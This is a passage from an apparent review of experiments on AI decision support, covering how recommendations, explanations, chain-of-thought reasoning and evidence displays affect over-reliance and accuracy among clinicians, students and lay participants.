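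- The standard output gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- The differential diagnosis listed the five most likely conditions in order, with a short justification for each.
- The chain of thought set out step-by-step reasoning that led to a diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard output. The 95% confidence interval for the 7.2-point difference runs from 0.3 to 14.2, so the benefit could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Neither the standard output nor the differential diagnosis significantly improved accuracy over working alone.

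Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct the model's errors. This would be the checking that designers hope for, but the model's diagnoses also differed between the formats. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave the standard output. Radiologists who simply copied it would therefore have been five percentage points more accurate with the step-by-step format.

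The researchers tried to correct for this in two ways. The chain of thought still performed better in a regression that controlled for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they kept only cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, they found no significant benefit. In those cases, radiologists were 94.0% accurate with the chain of thought, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis and 89.6% with the standard output, compared with 77.6% for those working alone. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this restriction also excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference, so it may hide a real effect.

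If the reasoning had exposed the model's errors, radiologists should have given its wrong diagnoses less often with the chain of thought than with the standard output. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they gave the model's diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with the chain of thought and 30.6% with the standard output. These percentages come from only a few cases, and not always the same ones in each format, but they give no sign that the reasoning helped radiologists catch mistakes. They also don't suggest that it made radiologists more likely to accept mistakes, as it did with the students and the lay people.

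*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) also found a benefit for specialists. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 magnified images of moles and melanomas, first with an AI's answer and then with the answer and an explanation. The explanation named the features that dermatologists look for and marked them in the image. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to performance on melanomas and on harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

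The dermatologists saw the same images both times, and the explanations always came second, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images again. A comparison group that saw the AI's answer without an explanation both times would have shown how much.

### Why the results differ

The effect of an explanation may depend on the user's expertise. Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder version of the skin task, in which they had to name the disease. Wrong recommendations hardly reduced the physicians' accuracy, whichever kind of explanation came with them. Xu told Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas lay people may use the explanation to form an opinion.

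However, the physicians had little accuracy to lose, since their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. With AI, it was right about 33% of the time, although the AI was right in roughly four out of five cases. The physicians must therefore have put another diagnosis first in more than half of the cases where the AI was right. The correct disease was among their top three about 60% of the time, so they often listed it second or third. Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient to the AI's errors, but the physicians also relied on the AI too little.

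Because the tasks differed in difficulty, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This is better evidence for the role of expertise than the comparison with lay people, but it doesn't show that experts benefit from explanations. The physicians improved most with the answer alone and least with the written explanation. The gap of about eight points was not statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction from the gap among radiologists. The written explanations did improve the match between how confident the physicians were and how often they were right.

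Skill gave students little protection in Khanna and colleagues' experiment either. When the researchers grouped students by the accuracy and confidence of their first answers, those who were accurate but unsure lost the most from explanations of wrong recommendations, falling from 22.4% to 10.0%. Students who were inaccurate but confident gained the most overall, by 9.9 points. This comparison was exploratory and the groups were small, but it makes sense that someone who doubts their correct answer is easy to talk out of it. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) reports that rationales also swayed evaluators' subjective ratings at all levels of expertise in the innovation experiment.

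The medical students all formed their own view first, yet explanations still drew many of them away from correct answers. Xu and colleagues compared showing people the AI's output before and after they gave a diagnosis. The order made little difference to final accuracy, either for lay people or for physicians. But seeing the output first increased the share of "deferential" participants, those who were wrong on every case the AI got wrong. The largest increase, 19 percentage points, was among physicians who read written explanations.

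Xu and colleagues call this clear evidence for letting clinicians answer first, but their measure doesn't distinguish deference from lack of skill. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still have a 70% to 80% chance of getting every one of those two or three cases wrong, and would count as deferential. The increase is suggestive, but the equal final accuracies are the more reliable result.

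Explanations may instead help when the user can check them against something other than the recommendation. For example, a radiologist can check the scan for a mass in the left lung that the explanation mentions. The medical students had no scan, and could only check an explanation against the case description. In one case, the AI recommended a statin for a 68-year-old man with a previous heart attack and abnormal blood fats, and its explanation listed his test results. A student could confirm every number, but the difficult part was deciding which drug was right given those results. Similarly, someone predicting whether a student will pass can confirm that the student has failed before, but not how much that should count.

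To check an explanation, the user needs to see the image and also know what a real warning sign looks like, as the lay people with the lopsided mole show. This could plausibly explain why the radiologists and dermatologists gained from explanations while the primary care physicians, who recognised few of the diseases without help, did not. But none of these experiments varied whether people could check the explanation, and the radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about equally often with and without the reasoning.

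Khanna and colleagues showed some students percentages, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, instead of a single recommended drug, hoping that visible uncertainty would make them more careful. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points among students who saw percentages and by 3.1 among those who saw a single drug. Khanna and colleagues conclude that percentages made the harm from explanations worse, but the difference between the two drops is small compared with the margins of error. Among students given an explanation, those who saw percentages were still more accurate on these cases (11.6%) than those who saw a single drug (7.3%). The percentages offered some protection against the AI's errors, and explanations may have removed part of it.

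When radiologists saw a list of five diagnoses, and the model's top diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, they gave that diagnosis 80% of the time, far more often than with the other formats. The lists were wrong on different cases from the other outputs, which may account for some of the gap. Although a list might be expected to encourage doubt, the top diagnosis in a ranked list is still a recommendation.

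Perhaps the most important difference is whether the model reasons before or after it has an answer. Marusich and colleagues told GPT-4o to give its prediction first and then explain it, and used only cases where the prediction stayed the same across the three styles. In the skin study, a separate classifier made the diagnosis and a language model then explained it. In both experiments, the explanation could only justify an answer that was already fixed. In the radiology study, the model worked through the case before giving a diagnosis, so the reasoning could change the diagnosis as well as the radiologist's opinion of it.

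Some of the benefit that Spitzer and colleagues attribute to showing the reasoning may therefore have come from having the model reason at all. One extra correct diagnosis in 20 is too little evidence to establish this. A study could test it by having the model reason step by step for every radiologist and showing the reasoning to only half of them.

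## Hiding the recommendation but keeping its explanation

Explanations misled medical students and lay people who could also see the answer that each explanation supported. A designer might therefore remove the answer and keep the explanation. An auditor who reads that a supplier recently changed its bank account, but does not see the word "fraudulent", has to work out what the change means and may think harder about the invoice. She may also learn that a changed account is a warning sign, which would help her with later invoices even when the tool is unavailable.

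### Three experiments with pairs of meals

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, used learning as a measure of whether people think about what an AI tells them. They reasoned that people learn from an explanation only if they process it, so someone who learns nothing from it probably gave it little thought.

Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact about nutrition, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. There were eight facts, each used in three questions, so each person answered 24 questions. The first question about each fact, the pre-test, measured what the participant already knew. The AI could help with the second, the intervention. The third, the post-test, came without help and measured what the participant had learned.

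Each experiment compared one kind of AI help with two conditions that had no AI. In one, participants answered and then found out whether they were right. In the other, they also read an explanation after answering, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat." Every participant went through all three conditions, with different facts in each.

The AI was a simulation called the Meal Assistant. In the first experiment, 251 people saw its recommendation and explanation before choosing a meal. In the second, which had a human-first design, 268 people chose a meal, then saw the recommendation and explanation, and could change their choice. In the third, 221 people saw the explanation but no recommendation. Gajos and Mamykina then repeated the third experiment with 300 new participants.

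The researchers measured improvement as a share of the possible improvement. Someone who gets one of three questions right on the pre-test and two of three later has gained one of a possible two, which counts as 0.5. A drop in score counts as a negative number, and no change counts as 0. The table shows the average improvement from the pre-test to the intervention ("with help") and from the pre-test to the post-test ("learning").

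| AI help | With help: AI | With help: right/wrong feedback only | Learning: AI | Learning: right/wrong feedback only | Learning: feedback and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.167 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own answer first, then both | 0.391 | 0.110 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.158 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's answers while they had it, but only the explanation on its own also taught them more than right-or-wrong feedback did. That effect was small to medium by the usual benchmarks (r = 0.23, where 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium). Repeating the experiment gave the same pattern, with effects of similar size.

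Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who have a recommendation can act on it without studying the explanation. Without a recommendation, they have to use the explanation themselves. If it is about avocados, for example, they have to read it and then look for the avocado. The idea came partly from research on navigation aids. In a 2018 study that they cite, people with a map showing their location found their way equally well whether or not it also had arrows for each turn, but those without the arrows learned more about the area.

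The human-first result is harder to explain. After answering, those participants read the same kind of sentence as people who received feedback and an explanation, but they learned much less from it. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may read feedback on their own answer more closely than optional advice, or take an explanation less seriously when it comes from an AI. Or the participants may simply have accepted or rejected the recommended meal.

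No single experiment compared all three kinds of AI help. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid workers. A repeat of the third with only volunteers got the same result, so recruitment probably doesn't explain the difference. Green arrows pointed to the explanation in the explanation-only design but to the recommended meal in the others, so people in the explanation-only design may have paid more attention to the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina think this mattered little, because people also learned from explanations given as feedback, which had no arrows. The experiments can't show how long the learning lasted, since the median paid participant finished everything in six minutes.

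The Meal Assistant was always right, although participants had been told it was right "most of the time but not always". The main limit of the experiments is therefore that they could not show over-reliance. A participant who just picked the meal with the avocado would have scored as well as one who thought carefully about both meals.

### The same design with an AI that makes mistakes

Gajos and a different team filled this gap two years later in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024). Their AI was wrong on more than a quarter of the questions. Participants read about fictional people and chose the better of two sets of exercises for each. One was Daniel, an obese 31-year-old cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible. An exercise expert had decided in advance which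 set was better.

For someone who wants flexibility, a set of exercises with pilates is better than one with running and rope skipping, and a helpful explanation would mention that pilates supports flexibility. When the AI favoured the worse set, its explanation was true but irrelevant to the person's goal. It might say, for example, that running would make the person exercise as intensely as they could.

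In the first experiment, with 316 people, explanations alone led to more over-reliance than the other forms of help, including a recommendation with an explanation. But this analysis was exploratory, and the comparison wasn't fair because, for many participants, software chose the form of help for each question, based partly on their personality and how well they were doing. People who got explanations alone may therefore have differed from the rest.

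The second experiment allowed a fairer comparison. Its 964 participants were assigned to groups at random. Of these, 160 saw only an explanation whenever they had help, and 146 always saw a recommendation with an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues predicted that people given only explanations would learn more but also over-rely more.

Both effects, on learning and on over-reliance, appeared only among people with a low "need for cognition", who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Both results were only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). They came from 76 people who saw explanations alone and 65 who also saw recommendations, each of whom faced only four wrong recommendations. The evidence on learning is especially weak, because an overall test across all six conditions found no significant difference. The over-reliance result is somewhat more credible, because it confirmed a prediction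 based on earlier data. It is a good reason not to assume that hiding the recommendation makes people more critical, but it isn't enough to show that hiding it generally makes over-reliance worse.

In the first experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much people learned and how much they over-relied on the AI (r = 0.008). Researchers had tended to assume that people over-rely on an AI because they don't think about what it tells them, in which case anything that makes them think should both teach them more and reduce over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that some people did think about the misleading explanations and found them plausible.

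The wording on the screen may have contributed. Participants who saw the recommendation knew that the AI preferred the set with running, so they could treat the remark about intensity as a weak argument for that set. Participants who saw only the explanation read it under a line that introduced it as "some remarks" that might help, and they may have taken it as neutral information about running. Nobody has tested this, but if it's right, hiding a recommendation can also keep users from realizing that they are reading one side of a case.

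The explanation also comes closer to answering the question in the nutrition task than in the exercise task. The fact about avocados more or less answers the question about fat, but choosing exercises for Daniel means weighing his goals against his health, safety and preferences, and the explanation covered only one of these. Buçinca and colleagues think the exercise task was hard to learn because their explanations gave facts about exercises but no guidance on how to weigh these considerations against each other.

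The two studies found different but compatible effects of need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking. In the meal experiments, people with a high need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than people with a low one (0.388 against 0.255). In the exercise experiment, explanations alone had an advantage over recommendations only for people with a low need for cognition. The first result compares two kinds of people using the same design, and the second compares two designs. People who enjoy thinking may read the explanation whether or not an answer appears beside it, in which case hiding the answer would change little for them.

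Buçinca and colleagues mainly wanted to train software to choose the best form of help for each question. When they trained it to maximise accuracy, it mostly showed recommendations with explanations when the AI was right, and often gave no help when the AI was wrong. People using it were more accurate than people who always saw explanations alone. However, the researchers gave the software data on whether the AI was right, which a real system wouldn't have.

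Real systems can also give false explanations. In the exercise experiments, even the explanations for wrong recommendations were true, so people could learn from all of them. If a tool generates false claims, a design that makes people study its explanations may teach them those claims too.

### Explanations that mean nothing without the answer

An explanation can also fail because people can't tell which answer it supports. Lai and Tan (2018) found this problem in a study of hotel reviews, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. Online workers judged whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or written by people who had only imagined their stay. A simple model that gave each word a weight classified 87% of the reviews correctly. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each.

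| What participants saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's prediction | 61.9% |
| The prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The prediction and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The prediction and a statement that the model was 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Other participants saw an explanation but no prediction. Highlighting the ten words that mattered most to the model improved accuracy slightly. Showing two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake, did not improve it significantly. The prediction alone improved accuracy significantly more than the better of the two kinds of highlighting.

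This result strongly favours showing the recommendation. People working alone did no better than a coin toss, so they had little judgement of their own for the model to distort. Even the most accurate group would have scored about 12 points higher by copying every prediction. Lai and Tan still see a drawback in showing predictions, because people have less control over a decision once a machine has suggested an answer.

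The highlights helped partly by persuading people to follow predictions, which even random highlights did. Participants followed 78.7% of predictions when the display highlighted the words that mattered to the model and 73.4% when it highlighted random words, which was still significantly more than with no highlights. The real highlights had a larger effect than the random ones, so they also carried some information.

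Without the prediction, most people probably had little idea what the highlights meant. Lai and Tan left out whether each word counted towards "genuine" or "fake", because that could have revealed the model's answer. A participant could see that the word "Chicago" mattered but not which answer it supported. Few readers would guess that it suggests a fake. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) explain in a follow-up study, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, that people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places in it.

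Even the small benefit from highlights alone may have depended on three practice reviews, for which participants then saw the correct answers. One participant noticed that the fake practice reviews contained the most "My's" and "I's", and looked for the same pattern in the other reviews.

The follow-up study therefore added training and colour-coded words. Some participants first read a list of typical signs of fake reviews, or worked through ten examples with the answers explained. Training alone raised accuracy to only about 60%. But when trained participants also saw words associated with fake reviews in red and words associated with genuine ones in green, they were right more than 70% of the time, about as often as participants who had more help.

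Lai and colleagues see this as a way to keep people in control without losing accuracy. But the colours nearly reveal the prediction. In one of their examples, the model classifies a review as fake, and seven of the ten highlighted words are red. A participant could work out the model's answer by counting colours, without reading the review.

The single-colour highlights hid the recommendation but were hard to use. Using red and green made the highlights easy to use but left the recommendation barely hidden. This trade-off will often arise when explaining a recommendation, because whatever helps a reader understand the explanation also helps them see which answer it supports. For example, "Avocados are a significant source of fat" is clear, but in a question about fat it also points to the meal with the avocado.

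### Asking new readers to guess the answer

A designer can check whether an explanation reveals the recommendation by asking people who haven't seen the recommendation to guess it. The guessers should be similar to the tool's users, since a dermatologist may recognise a diagnosis in a description that means nothing to a lay person. The designer splits them at random into two groups, shows one group only the case and the other the case with the explanation, and asks both "What did the system recommend?"

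The group without the explanation matters because some recommendations are easy to guess from the case alone. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) makes a similar distinction in judging explanations of a model's answers. A reader's correct prediction of the model's answer doesn't show that the explanation is good if the question makes the answer obvious or the explanation restates it.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* also suggests that it is normal for explanations to give the answer away. From a human-written explanation alone, a language model could infer the answer about 85% of the time in a collection of common-sense questions, and about 97% of the time in a collection about whether one sentence follows from another. The paper does not treat this as a fault, since a good explanation will often point clearly to the answer. It is a problem, however, when a designer relies on the answer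 staying hidden.

Suppose 100 people see only the invoices, and 60 of them correctly guess what the auditor's tool recommended. If 95 out of another 100 guess correctly when they also see the explanation, the explanation effectively reveals the recommendation, and the designer should expect it to sway people much as a visible recommendation would. If only 62 guess correctly, the recommendation is well hidden, but the explanation may be as obscure as the word "Chicago". The designer can test for this by checking whether people judge the invoices more accurately with the explanation than without it. With 100 people in each group, a difference of fewer than about 14 correct guesses could easily be chance.

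Cases where the tool is wrong are the best test of whether an explanation reveals the hidden recommendation. When the tool is right, readers who use the explanation to work out the correct answer will also guess the recommendation, even if the explanation doesn't reveal it directly. When the tool wrongly flags an honest invoice, most careful readers who see only the invoice should guess that the tool passed it. If most of those who also see the explanation guess that the tool flagged it, the explanation has revealed the recommendation.

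The test is worth repeating with people who have used the tool for a while. An auditor may not know at first how to interpret a remark about a bank account, but after 50 invoices she may have noticed that the tool mentions bank accounts only when it classifies an invoice as possibly fraudulent.

Using language models as the readers would be cheaper, but they may be able to do the task without the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports evidence that models in this role rely heavily on what they already know about the task, which makes the comparison without the explanation even more important. Models might also pick up hints that people would miss, so surprising results are worth checking with people.

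A display can fail this test and still be useful. The meal explanations would almost certainly fail it, yet they improved people's answers and taught them something about food. But if an organisation needs the auditor's answer as an independent check on the tool, an explanation that reveals the flag defeats the purpose of hiding it.

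## Showing evidence for and against every answer

An auditor who sees the reasons for a fraud flag, but not the flag itself, still sees the evidence for only one answer. If she suspects an honest mistake instead, nothing on the screen helps her test that idea. Miller therefore counts explanation-only designs as a version of Bluster, the friend who always has an opinion, though here Bluster pauses before giving it. In his alternative, which he calls hypothesis-driven design or evaluative AI, the user chooses which answers to examine.

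### Miller's case against recommending and then justifying

One of Miller's objections is that a system that recommends an answer also controls which answer the user spends time on. A doctor can ask why it recommended melanoma over a harmless mole, but the explanation will support melanoma and leave out the best reasons for thinking the mole is harmless. If she finds the case for melanoma weak, she has to start again without help.

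Miller also thinks recommendations fit badly with how people reason. In diagnosis, a person notices something puzzling, thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence for and against each, and provisionally accepts the one that fits best. Philosophers call this abductive reasoning. A doctor who receives a recommendation must also work out why the machine gave it. Explanations of the recommendation help with that extra task, but Miller wants tools that help with the diagnosis itself.

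He doesn't want tools to suppress hunches. He cites a 2003 study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on one idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good reason to make contrary evidence easy to find, although it doesn't show that people will look for it just because a tool offers it.

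Miller sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It puts the three most plausible of seven possible diagnoses in bold: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer) and actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by sun damage). If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against it. She can then do the same for any other diagnosis.

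Shortlisting three diagnoses out of seven is a mild recommendation, and it will mislead the doctor if the right diagnosis is one of the other four. Miller would include every option that is nearly as probable as the leading one, and perhaps hide the probabilities so that nobody fixates on the top of the list. A longer shortlist is less likely to omit the right diagnosis but gives the doctor more to read.

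Miller's paper proposes a framework but does not test it. He admits that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several answers is probably more work than judging one. He hopes people will engage more with a tool that follows their own line of thought.

### Weight of evidence

To build such a tool, a designer needs a way to measure how strongly each fact counts for each answer. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called weight of evidence. For an answer h and a fact x, it is

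woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) ÷ P(x | not h) ]

The fraction compares how common the fact is when the answer is true with how common it is when the answer is false. If the fact is equally common either way, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm, the weight, is 0, so the fact doesn't help. A positive weight supports the answer and a negative weight counts against it.

Suppose a tool sorts houses into low, medium and high prices, and the three classes are equally common. Before anyone looks at a particular house, the odds that its price is high are 1 to 2. One house has a good location, is old and has a fireplace.

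| Fact | How many times as common among high-priced houses as among the rest | Weight for "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Good location | 3 | +1.10 |
| Old house | 1/3 | −1.10 |
| Fireplace | 2 | +0.69 |
| Total | 2 | +0.69 |

The location and the age cancel out, leaving a total of log 2. The evidence therefore doubles the odds of a high price from 1:2 to 1:1, which raises the probability from 33% to 50%.

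A user who does the same sum for "low" and "medium" can usually work out the hidden recommendation. Le and colleagues point out that when all the answers are equally likely at the start, a system can choose the one with the largest total. (Adding up the weights is exact only if the facts are unrelated among the houses that aren't high-priced. This won't quite be true of a mixture of low- and medium-priced houses, so when the totals are close, the largest may belong to a different answer from the model's.) The guessing test for explanations would often show that this design reveals the recommendation too. But here the user also sees the evidence for and against the other answers, and can tell whether the recommended answer is far ahead or nearly tied with another.

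The user can also disagree with a weight. Le and colleagues allow for this by multiplying each weight by the importance the user gives that fact. If the user gives the fireplace an importance of 0, the total is 0 and the probability of a high price stays at 33%. Such changes make sense when the user has information that the model lacks. For example, a dermatologist should ignore a large weight for dense hair in a photograph of a mole. But the weight for a fireplace already reflects how strongly fireplaces are associated with prices in the data, so a user who discounts it just because fireplaces seem trivial may be discarding useful information.

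### House prices

Le and colleagues tested the design on 302 members of the public in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each person saw six facts about each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, and divided 100 points among low, medium and high prices according to how likely each was. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was right about six and wrong about six. The model's confidence was high for three houses in each group and low for the other three.

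The recommendation group saw the model's answer and a bar chart of the evidence for and against it. The explanation-only group saw the same chart without the answer or a label showing which price the evidence was about. The hypothesis-driven group saw no recommended answer but could use a menu to see a labelled chart for each of the three prices.

| | Recommendation | Explanation-only | Hypothesis-driven |
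|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |

The Brier score penalises misplaced confidence. Someone who puts 80 points on an answer scores 0.04 if it is right (0.2 squared) and 0.64 if it is wrong (0.8 squared). These scores are then averaged over all the houses. The hypothesis-driven group did significantly better than both other groups, and no group took significantly longer than another.

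The hypothesis-driven group, who could compare the evidence for all three prices, did better because they followed the model less often and were better at telling when to follow it. They gave the model's answer 75.6% of the time when it was right and 53.3% when it was wrong, a gap of 22 percentage points. The gap was only 8 points with a recommendation (82.2% against 73.9%) and under 5 with the explanation alone.

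The explanation-only group had an especially hard task. The instructions for one practice example ruled out "high" as the hidden answer because the construction was only average, and "low" because the house's age of 58 years would then have been stronger evidence. Lai and Tan's readers had the same problem with the highlighted word "Chicago". This difficulty makes the comparison a poor guide to explanation-only designs that people can easily read.

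The benefits of the hypothesis-driven design were also modest. All three groups had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 that anyone would get by putting 50 points on their favourite answer every time, whether or not it was right. Nobody worked without the AI, so we can't tell from the results whether any of the designs helped. The hypothesis-driven group also followed fewer of the model's right answers than the recommendation group did. That was worthwhile with a model that was wrong half the time, but might not be with a more accurate one.

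People who could choose what to examine did not differ significantly from the recommendation group in their ratings of control, trust, difficulty and preference. Le and colleagues suggest that people might notice a difference if they could try both designs.

### When all the evidence is misleading

Le and colleagues asked another 95 people about the same houses and had them explain each answer in writing. They recruited a separate group because having to give reasons makes people think harder. After discarding poor responses, they sorted 1,031 explanations by whether the person had used the model's evidence or relied only on the facts about the house and their own knowledge.

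On 10 of the 12 houses, people in the hypothesis-driven group cited the model's evidence more often than people in the other two groups. People given a recommendation tended to check it against the facts, and one overruled it because it didn't account for the age of a very old house. People given unlabelled evidence mostly ignored it. People in the hypothesis-driven group, who could compare the answers, sometimes noticed that two were nearly tied and relied on their own judgement.

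For one house, every fact supported "medium" and there was strong evidence against "high". All the participants chose "medium", but the price was high.

Hiding the recommendation couldn't have helped here, because the evidence and the recommendation come from the same calculation. When the model's confidence is low, its evidence will usually be mixed, which gives a user who compares the answers some warning. But when the model is wrong with high confidence, its evidence will usually point firmly to the wrong answer, so comparing the answers only confirms the mistake. To catch it, the user would need information the model lacks, such as that the house has a famous architect. Participants in this experiment had only the six facts the model used.

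### Incomes

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a much less encouraging result. 375 people in Germany saw 20 facts about each of four real people, such as their age, education and working hours, and estimated the probability that the person's income was above the median. Participants received £3 plus a bonus of up to £6 that depended on their Brier score. The four people were drawn from a set of 20, and the AI, a simple statistical model, would have been correct for 15 of those 20.

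Some participants saw the AI's evidence from the start, as bar charts with a written summary. Participants in the evaluative AI group had to press one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it.

| Group | Participants | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
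| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The group with only a recommendation had the best average score and the evaluative AI group had the worst, although Kornowicz had predicted that the evaluative AI group would do best. The differences between the five groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.154 after correcting for multiple tests). Participants reported about the same mental workload in every group.

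Despite this result, the five designs may not work equally well. The gap between the best and worst groups is about three standard errors, based on a rough calculation from the published averages. That would normally be fairly strong evidence of a difference, but it is weaker here because the gap is the largest of ten possible comparisons, and because Kornowicz's test, which uses ranks, is less sensitive to a few very bad scores than a comparison of averages. Still, the result is some evidence against evaluative AI.

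Of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group, 57 (62.6%) opened both kinds of evidence every time. They usually opened one within seconds of the other, which looks more like opening everything than testing a hunch. Kornowicz suggests that the bonuses may have been too small to make the evidence seem worth reading, or that people didn't trust an AI whose accuracy they hadn't seen for themselves.

Lack of interest can't fully explain the poor score, though. People who skip the evidence should do about as well as people with no AI, not worse. The shortfall may be chance, since each person made only four estimates. If it is real, the evidence must have misled some of those who read it, or perhaps made them overconfident.

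### Why the two experiments disagree

The results differ partly because the experiments compared different things. Le and colleagues' hypothesis-driven group saw a chart from the start (the one for "low"), so in that respect it was more like Kornowicz's evidence-only group than the evaluative AI group. Kornowicz's evidence-only group scored 0.185, slightly better than the 0.201 of people who saw the same evidence with a recommendation. The gap could easily be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as Le and colleagues' result. Kornowicz's best-scoring group saw a recommendation with no evidence, a condition Le and colleagues didn't test.

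The recommendations also contained different amounts of information. Le and colleagues' model gave only an answer, such as "medium", so the recommendation group couldn't see how close the other prices had come to being chosen. Kornowicz's AI gave a probability, such as 73%, which showed its uncertainty. People could also enter that probability as their own estimate, and copying it every time would have given them a Brier score of about 0.178. Much of the advantage of seeing the evidence for every answer may come from seeing the model's uncertainty. If so, a recommendation with a well-calibrated probability could provide the same benefit with less reading.

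The AI's accuracy also matters. Le and colleagues' model was wrong on half of the houses, so a design that made people less likely to follow it could prevent many errors. Kornowicz's AI was wrong less often, about a quarter of the time.

Kornowicz mentions several other differences. People had to weigh 20 facts instead of six, and they read written summaries as well as charts because people in an earlier trial had struggled to understand the charts. There is also little to explore with only two answers, since any reason to expect a high income is a reason not to expect a low one. Miller's tool would be more useful to a doctor with three plausible diagnoses. But Benk and Miller, whose word puzzles also had two possible answers, found no difference in Brier scores either, so only one of these three experiments shows an improvement in people's answers.

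### Tests with professionals

Miller intended his framework for important decisions by people with expertise, but none of the participants in these experiments had been recruited for their expertise. The experiment in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the use he intended. Its participants were 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians who treat injured patients. They watched 12 simulated emergencies involving children and decided, under time pressure, whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

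In some cases the participants had no AI. In others, a display summarised the findings as they came in and marked which vital signs were abnormal. In the rest, the same display added a risk score and a recommendation once all the information had arrived. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

When people saw both the summary and the recommendation, their odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times those with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). When they saw only the summary, the odds were 1.26 times those with no AI, which was not a significant improvement (0.79 to 1.98). The odds were 1.44 times as high with both as with the summary alone, but this difference was also not significant (0.96 to 2.14). Neither display slowed people down.

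This is some of the best evidence for showing professionals a recommendation, but the recommendation may not explain the whole difference in accuracy. Clinicians often settled on a final answer before the recommendation appeared. Those early answers were right 64% of the time in the cases with a recommendation and 55% in the cases with only the summary, although the two displays were identical up to that point. Part of the gap arises because mistakes that clinicians later corrected are not counted among the early answers. But clinicians switched from a wrong answer to a right one in only 15 of the 306 decisions where a correct recommendation appeared. Chance or differences between the cases may account for some of the rest.

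The recommendations did little visible harm. Clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one only twice when the recommendation was wrong. Twelve participants said they ignored the recommendations altogether. Others said a conflicting recommendation made them stop and think, and one emergency physician found this useful even when the AI was wrong.

Mastrianni and colleagues suspect that the summary didn't challenge people's first impressions in the same way. A list of abnormal vital signs gives a doctor who has already decided on a transfusion no reason to reconsider. Miller's design would include evidence against that decision, so this experiment tests a weaker form of his idea. It also tests the idea under severe time pressure, which he did not intend it for.

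The pilots in *Beyond Recommendations* seem to have benefited more from help without a recommendation. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) adds that they accepted continuous support more readily than recommendations and over-relied on it less, but took about as long to decide with either. Like the clinicians' summary, this support helped them gather information and did not give the arguments for and against each airport.

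*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a dermatology tool that is much closer to Miller's sketch. The user uploads an image of a skin lesion to a web application, picks one of seven diagnoses and sees which features count for and against it. The tool's models were about as accurate as the ordinary image classifiers they were based on, so generating evidence in this form need not make a system less accurate. But the researchers tested only the models, on 140 images, and left assessment by dermatologists for later. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) applies Miller's framework in a long-running clinical case study, which is a good way to learn what clinicians need but not to compare their accuracy under two designs.

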